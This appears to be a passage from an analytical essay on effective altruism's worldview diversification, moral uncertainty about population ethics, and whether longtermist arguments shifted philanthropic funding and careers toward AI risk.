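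Variance normalization, the rescaling meant to give each view "equal say", could supply the missing terms. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, said in *AMA* (2021), a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, that fairness agreements are "closely related" to this method. If we measure the spread over every possible pair of splits in the example, the method gives the longtermist all $100 million when the risk is high and nothing when it is low. On average, this leaves the near-termist no better off than an even split would.

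Karnofsky had already listed variance normalization in 2018 as one of several tools that might help identify fairness agreements. This is a more specific link to Oxford than anything in the 2016 post, but he called his view "quite unsettled" and adopted no formula. The idea was also hard to explain. In a forum thread about Cotra's podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Eevee, 2021), one listener had reread the transcript and still couldn't follow the section on fairness agreements. Another, who had read a lot about moral uncertainty, thought the approach might be new.

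### Can separate buckets waste money?

Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, thinks separate budgets can leave everyone worse off. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) considers a funder that gives each cause a fixed amount every year. Because opportunities change, the funder in effect trades one good for another at different rates in different years.

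Suppose an extra $1 million spent on humans buys 1,000 healthy years of life this year but only 400 next year. Spent on hens, it buys 200,000 better years of life this year and 800,000 next year. Moving $1 million from hens to humans this year, and the same amount back next year, yields an extra 600 human years and 600,000 hen years. Fixed budgets rule out this trade, even though it benefits both groups and is therefore a gain however much a hen matters.

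Sempere accepted that trades between worldviews could fix the problem but disliked the resulting exchange rates, which would depend on things like negotiating skill. He preferred to estimate the relative value of the causes. He guessed that better estimates would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions of dollars.

Richard Ngo replied, in the comments on Sempere's post, that a funder with only one worldview would have the same problem if it spent a fixed amount each year. Letting each worldview save and borrow across years would solve it. In the example above, the human bucket would spend an extra $1 million this year and the hen bucket would spend an extra $1 million next year, which produces the same gains without a trade. Karnofsky's plan partly allowed for this, because each bucket would have its own standard for spending or saving. But he also wanted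 stable yearly budgets for each cause so that specialist staff could plan, and stable budgets create the problem Sempere described.

Ngo was more cautious about loans between worldviews. People worried about AI risk might grow more alarmed each year and keep borrowing from the farm animal budget, promising to repay it when they were less worried. Separate buckets are meant to protect the animals' share in case the AI worldview is badly wrong. The extinction-risk deal has the same weakness if longtermists supply the risk estimate that sets their own share.

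Sempere also imagined a world with only one animal left, a koala, which would receive the whole animal budget. Michael St Jules pointed out that Open Philanthropy's bucket was for an animal-inclusive worldview, which also cares about humans and would spend the money on them. Sempere conceded the point. St Jules also argued that Sempere's preferred solution "assumes away" most of the problem of moral uncertainty by supposing that there is one coherent set of values to discover.

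### What justifies a bucket for humans only?

Chappell supports worldview diversification but thinks the human-centric bucket is poorly justified. He argues in *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking* that if near-term welfare is what matters, it is hard to see why helping huge numbers of shrimp shouldn't come before helping poor people, unless one simply favors one's own species. He suspects the real motive for the bucket is to stay close to common sense.

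He proposes three different buckets: pure suffering reduction, reliable growth in humanity's capacities, and high-impact long shots. Global health belongs in the second because healthy people go on to do other good things. One could then justify most of the existing health grants without saying that animals don't count.

Commenters doubted that it would. One argued that a funder interested in capacities would choose people by their future ability to contribute, and should probably stop targeting extreme poverty. Chappell answered that cost differences are likely to matter more, since saving a life is so much cheaper in poor countries. Another commenter objected that many people fund health work because they think saving a human life is valuable in itself. Chappell doubted that most people's reasons were coherent, but his replacement leaves out this one, which many of them would give first.

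The dispute has practical consequences. *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin* (AW is animal welfare and GH is global health) repeats its author's 2023 forum argument that Open Philanthropy should give most of its near-term money to animals. The 2023 argument relied on an estimate that the best animal work was about 1,000 times as cost-effective as the best alternatives.

Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, replied that the foundation estimated the gap in cost-effectiveness between its next animal grant and its next human one at less than a factor of ten. She interpreted a factor of 1,000 to mean that moving a hen to better conditions for 0.85 years was worth a year of human life. She said Karnofsky's figure of 200 hens per dollar came from a quick calculation based on early successes, and that the foundation had since funded many of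 the best opportunities. The foundation also used lower moral weights for animals than Rethink Priorities did, though she declined to publish them.

Oehlsen thought a factor of ten was well within the margin of error. But her figures already allow for diminishing returns, because they compare the next grants in each area. A risk-neutral funder who trusted its best estimate, however rough, would move money towards animals until the gap closed. Oehlsen said the foundation hadn't decided whether to equalize returns or keep separate standards. So she disputed the size of the gap but didn't explain why humans should have a separate bucket.

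Rejecting Rethink Priorities' weights doesn't necessarily remove the gap either. According to the follow-up post, Carl Shulman was unmoved by those weights but still favored animal welfare over the foundation's other near-term grants at the margin, because so few people fund it. Another critic preferred to weigh animals by neuron count and still found animal charities ahead by a factor of about ten.

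### Other rules, other budgets

Changing the rule for combining worldviews can also change a funder's budget, even if the worldviews and credences stay the same. Rethink Priorities showed this with its Moral Parliament Tool, a model in which users give seats to worldviews and choose how the delegates divide money among 19 hypothetical projects.

Rethink Priorities built an "EA parliament" based roughly on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, about 67% of whom identified with utilitarianism. Utilitarian views got two-thirds of the seats, and a quarter of those seats went to negative utilitarians, who care about preventing suffering but not about creating pleasure. The delegates considered nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk.

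| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My favourite theory | Catastrophic risk |
| Maximizing expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | A mixture, with surprisingly little for standard global health |
| Moral marketplace (each worldview spends its own share) | The widest spread |
| Nash bargaining (worldviews can also bargain over their shares) | Nearly the same as the marketplace |

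Open Philanthropy's buckets work much like the moral marketplace, with fairness agreements as a form of bargaining. This choice of rule largely explains why the foundation spreads its money widely. Someone who preferred to maximize expected choiceworthiness could accept all the foundation's credences and still reject its budget.

A defender of buckets can reply that every funder has to choose some rule, including one who uses a single measure. Three of the six rules led to diversifying across causes, and Rethink Priorities found that the general pattern held even without diminishing returns. This supports buckets only modestly, because the marketplace and bargaining rules give every worldview a share from the start.

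The factual inputs matter too. One project, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of threats to humanity's survival to win safety laws. When Rethink Priorities multiplied the assumed scale of its benefits by ten, both expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining came to favor it, but approval voting didn't. The researchers had chosen the default scales partly to produce intuitive rankings, and they struggled to agree on many of the other settings. Their results are better evidence that the rules conflict than of how to divide a real budget.

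### The case today

Coefficient Giving's current account of the policy, *Worldview Diversification*, names four worldviews. Global Health and Wellbeing generally favors measurable gains, often for very poor people. Global Catastrophic Risk focuses on unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential. Scientific and Technological Progress values discoveries that build on one another, and the Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern to other animals. Science was a practical bucket in 2018 but is now a worldview. The account doesn't mention fairness agreements or the bucket for straightforward charity.

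The order of the arguments has also changed. In 2016 Open Philanthropy began with expected value, followed by the deal behind the veil of ignorance and then the practical benefits. Coefficient Giving now begins with incommensurability, which it considers the "most compelling" ground, and puts expected value second. This protects the policy from the problem that large ratios posed for the 2016 argument. Coefficient Giving accepts that diminishing returns are a weaker reason to diversify when one worldview looks overwhelmingly better than the rest, but says incommensurability is why it doesn't believe it is in that situation.

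The policy therefore depends more heavily on a disputed philosophical claim, which Coefficient Giving calls "controversial". Animals are a difficult case for it. MacAskill's reasoning implies that two views that differ only on whether animals count share a natural scale. On that scale, animals may well dominate near-term giving. Coefficient Giving answers that worldviews can disagree about what kind of thing matters as well as how much. For instance, some people think that adding up suffering across species misses what is distinctively bad about human suffering. That answer is reasonable for someone who holds such a view, but it doesn't help a funder whose only doubt is how much a chicken's pain counts.

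Coefficient Giving says it generally divides money among worldviews according to how credible or well supported it finds each one, and accepts that it will therefore "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". It doesn't claim to have "a precise formula for balancing worldviews", and it doesn't publish credences that would let an outsider work out the shares.

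## Did longtermist arguments move money and careers towards AI risk?

The choice between dividing money by credence and maximizing expected choiceworthiness matters most for longtermism, because so many people could live in the future. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) worked out when a moral view that one mostly doubts still determines which option has the highest expected choiceworthiness. They compared several population axiologies, which rank outcomes that contain different numbers of people. These included the total view, the average view, and "person-affecting" views, which count only people who already exist or who will exist whatever we choose.

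### How a small credence can decide everything

Their simplest case adds one person. Suppose N people have an average welfare of 80, and we could add someone with a welfare of 40. On the total view that is a gain of 40, however large N is. On the average view it is a loss of 40/(N + 1), which shrinks as N grows. For someone with 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view, the weighted gain is 0.4 and the weighted loss is 39.6/(N + 1), so she should add the person once N exceeds 98. If she multiplied the average view's values by a million, she should add the person once N exceeded about 99 million. Whatever scale she chooses, her decision matches the total view's once the population is large enough.

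Similar reasoning applies to extinction. Greaves and Ord assume that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people per century, which makes 70 trillion future people. They also suppose that the present generation can cut the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare, a loss equivalent to 7 million lives. On the total view, the lower risk also adds an expected 700 million lives, so the net gain is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view. The sacrifice is therefore worthwhile for anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting view. In their example about settling other planets, the ratio of gain to loss is 100 million to one.

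The same reasoning can determine a budget. Suppose $100 million would cut extinction risk by one in a million, and 10¹⁴ people will live if humanity survives. A funder with 1% credence in the total view would count this as 0.01 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 1 million expected lives saved. The same money spent on bed nets, at $3,200 per life, would save about 31,000. A funder who maximizes the weighted sum would therefore spend the whole budget on extinction risk unless their credence fell below about 0.03%. In a moral parliament, the total view would have 1% of the seats and might get about $1 million, or more if its delegates traded away their votes on everything else.

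These results depend on a scale that gives helping an existing person the same value under both views. Greaves and Ord found that with variance normalization or a similar method, one view can still override the other, but only under some versions of the method and in more complicated circumstances.

They also discuss critical-level views, on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. The stakes on these views also grow with the population, so they combine with the total view rather than being outweighed by it. For example, a 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a threshold of α is equivalent to a 50% credence in a threshold of α/5. If future lives will probably be mediocre, or the threshold is high, a large future population becomes a reason against survival.

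Greaves and Ord doubt that any other serious view opposes survival more and more strongly as the future population grows. Negative utilitarianism arguably does, because a larger future could contain more suffering. For anyone who takes it seriously, a large future population isn't enough to settle whether to favour survival, because that also depends on how much suffering the future will hold.

### Is this fanaticism?

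An obvious objection is that the method requires someone who is 99% sure that possible future people don't count to act as if those people outweigh everyone alive. Greaves and Ord have "some sympathy" with readers who would rather give up expected value across moral views than accept this. The method also leads to a version of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If the combined threshold is close to zero, for any population of very happy people, one should prefer some vastly larger population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit raised this as a problem for people who hold the total view, but the method extends it to people who think the total view is almost certainly false.

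Greaves and Ord reply that the conclusion is easier to accept under uncertainty. Most rival views rank the happy population only modestly higher, while the total view ranks the larger population higher by an enormous amount. People make similar choices about ordinary risks, such as locking a bicycle even when the chance of theft that day is below 5%.

One can also reply that a 1% credence in the total view isn't tiny, unlike the one-in-a-billion credence in an infinite wrong that gave fanaticism its name, and that the total view has many serious defenders. This reply addresses the moral credence but not the one-in-a-million effect on extinction.

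Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every way of handling such small probabilities has implausible consequences. In one series of gambles, each has a 1% lower chance of winning than the one before but a prize a thousand times larger. Each step looks like an improvement, yet after about 1,400 steps the chance of winning is below one in a million. Anyone who refuses the last gamble must either turn down a huge improvement at some step because of a very small loss in probability, or reject the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. This makes fanaticism harder to dismiss but doesn't show that it is right. Even in a moral parliament, delegates for the total view may spend their 1% on long shots.

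### What the philosophers recommended

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI with the wrong goals at one in ten. He argued from moral uncertainty that neglecting a real duty to protect the future would be far worse than wasting some resources on protecting it without having a duty to. He also gave reasons that don't depend on future people, such as the harm to everyone now alive.

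Greaves and MacAskill estimated the value of spending on AI risk in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a working paper they revised in 2021. They assumed that the chance of an AI catastrophe within a century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. This would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, or by one in a million per $100 million. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the smallest of their estimates, each $100 would do as much good as saving 100 lives. They acknowledged that readers who reject fanaticism might resist the argument.

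In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill was more concerned with AI's power to entrench the values of whoever controls it. Following Greaves and Ord, he treated uncertainty about population ethics as a reason to act on a low but positive critical level. His practical advice was more cautious. He recommended doing what looks good on many assumptions, keeping options open and learning more.

In his 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill argued that longtermists had focused too much on humanity's survival. For example, if humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10% of its potential, eliminating the risk of extinction would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the potential value, while eliminating the shortfall would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, or 36 times as much. The same year, he urged effective altruists to work on the whole transition to advanced AI, including the welfare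 of AI systems and the danger that a few people could use AI to seize power. His case for AI work therefore no longer relied mainly on preventing extinction.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, two years before Greaves and Ord published their paper. People were already making similar arguments, including Nick Bostrom in a 2003 paper on the lives lost by delaying space settlement, but Open Philanthropy's co-founder didn't give them as reasons for the funding at the time.

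Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, recalled first hearing in 2007 about the danger of AI with the wrong values. He was puzzled that hardly anyone with relevant expertise seemed worried, and guessed that the experts had good reasons. He changed his mind as he got to know AI researchers, saw how people received Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He came to trust effective altruists' judgment more because they had noticed an important problem early. He also became more willing to take seriously a simple argument that had a surprising conclusion but in which nobody could find a flaw.

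His summary contains no argument about population ethics. He called his change of mind "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI, so the best evidence suggests that facts and expertise shaped that decision, along with the movement's influence.

Karnofsky's 2018 update for Open Philanthropy contains more evidence of longtermist influence. He had come to give the long-term view "substantially more weight" over the previous three years, partly because the people he considered most thoughtful about effective altruism tended to favor it. He credited the movement with bringing the case for longtermism to Open Philanthropy's attention. He also cited Greaves and Ord in a footnote to his claim that longtermism has the most value at stake.

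Karnofsky's intuitions still favored helping people who would exist anyway. But he put the chance at "easily over 10%" that he would eventually think preventing extinction worth at least a trillion times more than a count of present lives suggests. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 100 billion. He argued that if the population ethics was more reasonable than it seemed to him, the stakes would be far greater than on any other worldview. This is essentially Greaves and Ord's argument, since it gives weight to a moral view he doubted because of the stakes if it were true. He stopped well short of their conclusion, though, expecting longtermist causes to get at least half the money rather than nearly all of it. He also had other reasons for that share, including how few philanthropists funded such work and how unusual the present moment seemed if he was right about AI. The footnote shows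 that he knew the paper, but doesn't establish that it changed the plan.

Karnofsky also noted that a large enough reduction in catastrophic risk could be worthwhile for the present generation alone. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $100 million to cut extinction risk by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, about a quarter as many as spending it on bed nets. But this result depends on their assumption that the risk from AI is 0.1%. If the risk is 10%, as Ord thinks, and the same money still prevents the same fraction of it, the money would save an expected 800,000 people, about 25 times as many as bed nets would. Someone who accepts those numbers can prefer AI work to bed nets without counting future generations, although she might still prefer campaigns for hens.

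### Where the money went

The recent growth is very large. The table uses figures from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

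Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, Alexander Berger had warned in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026.

Berger put the organization's total giving for 2025 at over $1 billion, up more than 50%. The AI work therefore grew from about a quarter of the total to about a third, and AI and biosecurity together came to about 40%. Karnofsky had expected longtermist causes to receive half or more, but he was planning for all the capital over many years, and the table leaves out any other longtermist grants.

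Global health still receives the most money across the wider movement. *Historical EA funding data* (2022) counted $2.6 billion in public grants since 2012, about 63% of it for global health. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026), which covers a different set of organizations, put global health at roughly 50%, animal welfare at 10% and catastrophic risks at 30%, up from 20% in 2024. Funding for global health hasn't fallen in absolute terms. Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, compared with $75 million for GiveWell's top charities in 2017. GiveWell planned to grant at least $500 million in total. Some smaller funders focus far more on AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of $34 million to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

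Grant records are often late or incomplete, which can make these trends misleading. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) at first appeared to show a steady decline in the movement's grants since 2022, with longtermist grants down 13% by 2024 and global health grants down 9%. Readers pointed out that Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing as much as half of the organization's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The compiler added other sources and withdrew the conclusion.

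Even accurate totals wouldn't show why the money moved. Concern for future people should increase funding for work on any threat to humanity's survival, but the 2025 data suggested that Open Philanthropy's AI grants had risen while its other catastrophic-risk grants stayed about level. That looks more like a response to news about AI than a change in moral outlook. Biosecurity funding has since grown by about the same proportion as AI funding, which makes the pattern less clear.

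Coefficient Giving's stated reasons for expanding are also mostly about facts. Many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, and it wants charities to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. Berger wrote that he at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that he changed his mind because of years of rapid progress that he had expected to slow down. Neither document appeals to population ethics. But the people who now run the program inherited it from people who did consider such arguments, and progress in AI can't easily explain why Open Philanthropy started the program seven years before ChatGPT, when few philanthropists took the subject seriously.

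Surveys of the movement also leave it unclear whether longtermist arguments changed people's minds. In the 2019 EA Survey, global poverty was the most popular single cause, but the long-term future came first when respondents had to choose between broad categories. The most engaged respondents favored long-term causes more than others did. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who spend time on them, or people who aren't persuaded become less involved.

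### Why 80,000 Hours chose AGI

Careers have moved along with the money. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Berger reported that the first cohort had five fellows, and that MATS now runs several cohorts of around 100 a year and admits 4–7% of applicants. Berger also reported that over 80% of alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. These figures show how many people moved into the field, but not whether they did so out of concern for distant generations or for their own families.

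80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, while still advising on many others. In March 2025 it decided to put its new effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Its main reasons, given in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), were that AGI might arrive soon, the risks were serious, and few people were working on them. It also saw a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms were fixed.

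None of these reasons is a new moral argument, and 80,000 Hours denied that its values had changed. It still aimed to do the most good "for others over the long term". Longtermism was therefore already part of how it chose problems, and it had changed only its estimate of when AGI would arrive. 80,000 Hours (2025) originally called AGI by 2030 plausible, but in early 2026 it changed the wording to "within the next decade" and said it thought 2030–2035 more likely than any earlier date.

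Critics mostly objected to the loss of breadth. One commenter on the announcement argued that newer projects couldn't quickly replace an adviser with thirteen years of experience and a trusted name. The commenter also argued that if transformative AI was five years away, the world needed specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, including those who doubted the timeline. The commenter wanted a separate brand for the AI work. 80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a second website and might still launch one, but first had to decide how to use its existing staff and site. It said the site didn't reflect how urgent it thought AI was. It would keep its older material online and still cover pandemics and nuclear weapons where that helped the arrival of AGI go well.

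*The soul of EA is in trouble* makes the broader complaint that 80,000 Hours now treats the comparison of causes as finished. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that the organisation was still comparing problems such as AI-assisted coups, the welfare of digital minds and AI with the wrong goals. These are real comparisons, but only between problems within AI.

Another critic, who worked on AI and mostly accepted strong longtermism, thought a central organization should still hedge, because ranking extinction risk above every other cause might require fanaticism. 80,000 Hours staff replied that the risk from AGI was high enough to justify the ranking without fanaticism, though the argument might require some concern for future people. As the bed-net comparison shows, the answer depends heavily on whether the risk is closer to 0.1% or 10%.

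Karnofsky's case for spreading money relies on diminishing returns, so it applies only partly to 80,000 Hours, which said it didn't yet have enough staff to cover AI safety well. 80,000 Hours also named other groups, such as Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, that could advise people interested in other causes. But many people first encounter effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, so its choice affects who hears about those causes. It accepted that they would become more neglected, and described the decision as "taking a bet" that might not succeed.
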